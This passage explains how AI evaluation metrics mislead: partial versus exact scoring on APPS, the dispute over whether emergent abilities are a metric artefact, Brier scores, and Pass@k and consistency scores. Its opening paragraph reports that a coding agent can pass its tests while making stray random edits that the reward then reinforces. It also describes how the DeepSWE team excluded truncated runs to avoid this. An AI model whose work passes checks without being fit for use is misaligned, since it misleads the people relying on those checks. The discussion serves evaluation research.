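Code can also pass its tests without being fit to use. The DeepSWE team warns that an agent may fix a fault early without realising it, then make random changes to other files. If the tests still pass, an exact reward reinforces the unwanted changes along with the fix. The team therefore excluded runs that ended because the agent ran out of time, steps or text, so that only deliberately submitted work could earn a reward.

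### Two scores on the same benchmark

The APPS benchmark showed the difference between partial and exact scores early on. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), used both the average share of tests passed and strict accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the program passed every test. The best model at the time, GPT-Neo, passed 10.15% of tests on average and had a strict accuracy of 1.12%, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers open source benchmarks measuring quality of AI generated code*.

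With $F = 0.1015$ and $P = 0.0112$, the gap formula implies that the average failed program passed about 9% of its tests. Failed programs therefore contributed nearly nine-tenths of the partial score. A reader who took 10.15% to be the share of problems solved would overestimate that share by a factor of nine.

Models now solve far more problems, but partly correct programs remain common during training. When Li and colleagues trained a model on partial credit, 47% of the programs in groups where rewards differed passed some but not all of their tests.

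### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Exact scoring can make an improving language model look as though it has learned nothing, whereas partial credit could make a failing cellular automaton rule look successful.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so researchers could not have predicted the larger models' performance from the smaller models' scores.

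In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in larger models' abilities can come from the choice of metric. Exact match gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. According to Quanta Magazine, when they used metrics that showed larger models getting more of the digits right, the jump became a gradual rise.

The table shows how this could happen with ten-digit answers if errors in different digits are independent. The figures are calculated, not measured.

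| Chance that each digit is right | Average digits right, out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The first three models improve by a full digit at each step, but all three would score close to zero on exact match. On a test of 100 sums, the first would get none right about 90% of the time.

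The main reply is that a smooth metric may not measure the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to two metrics for multiple-choice questions, one of which is the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. That probability can rise even if the model has not become better at telling right options from wrong ones.

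The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75, which looks much better even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

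The paper also reports jumps that remain under continuous metrics. It compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain point, then began to improve. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the paper therefore proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and those with lower loss have it.

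The reply weakens the general claim that emergence is a mirage, but not the explanation for addition, because counting correct digits clearly measures part of that task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

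Part of the disagreement disappears if the two scores are used for different purposes. Someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets nine digits in ten right, so for them the ability does appear late and quickly. A researcher who wants advance warning is better served by per-digit accuracy, but the warning is imprecise because one carrying mistake can spoil several digits. When nine digits in ten are right, the share of fully correct sums could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, depending on how the errors are distributed across the sums.

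The jump in the Manufactoria experiment may also have been less sudden than it looks. Sun and colleagues describe it using the share of programs that passed every test, which would stay near zero even if the programs were steadily passing more tests. The share of tests passed during those 450 steps would show whether the improvement was sudden.

### Right once or right every time

An exact score on one try doesn't measure how reliably a model succeeds. The DeepSWE agent solved 42.2% of its tasks on an average try and 71.0% at least once in 16 tries (Pass@16). Its failures were concentrated on certain tasks, and 29% of all tasks were never solved. If every task had the same 42.2% chance of success, the agent would almost certainly have solved nearly all of them at least once. Pass@16 is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt, but it overstates how well an agent does when it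 gets only one attempt.

A consistency score is a stricter measure that counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly on every one of several tries, which can include close variants of the question. Suppose a model is right on 97% of all tries but makes at least one mistake on 14% of the questions. Its average score is 97%, but its consistency score is 86%. It fails the questions in that 14% on only about one try in five, so a single try at one of them would usually miss the weakness.

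A consistency score also depends on how many tries it requires. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right 86% of the time, but twenty in a row only 54% of the time. Two models' consistency scores are therefore comparable only if both models had to pass the same number of tries and variants.
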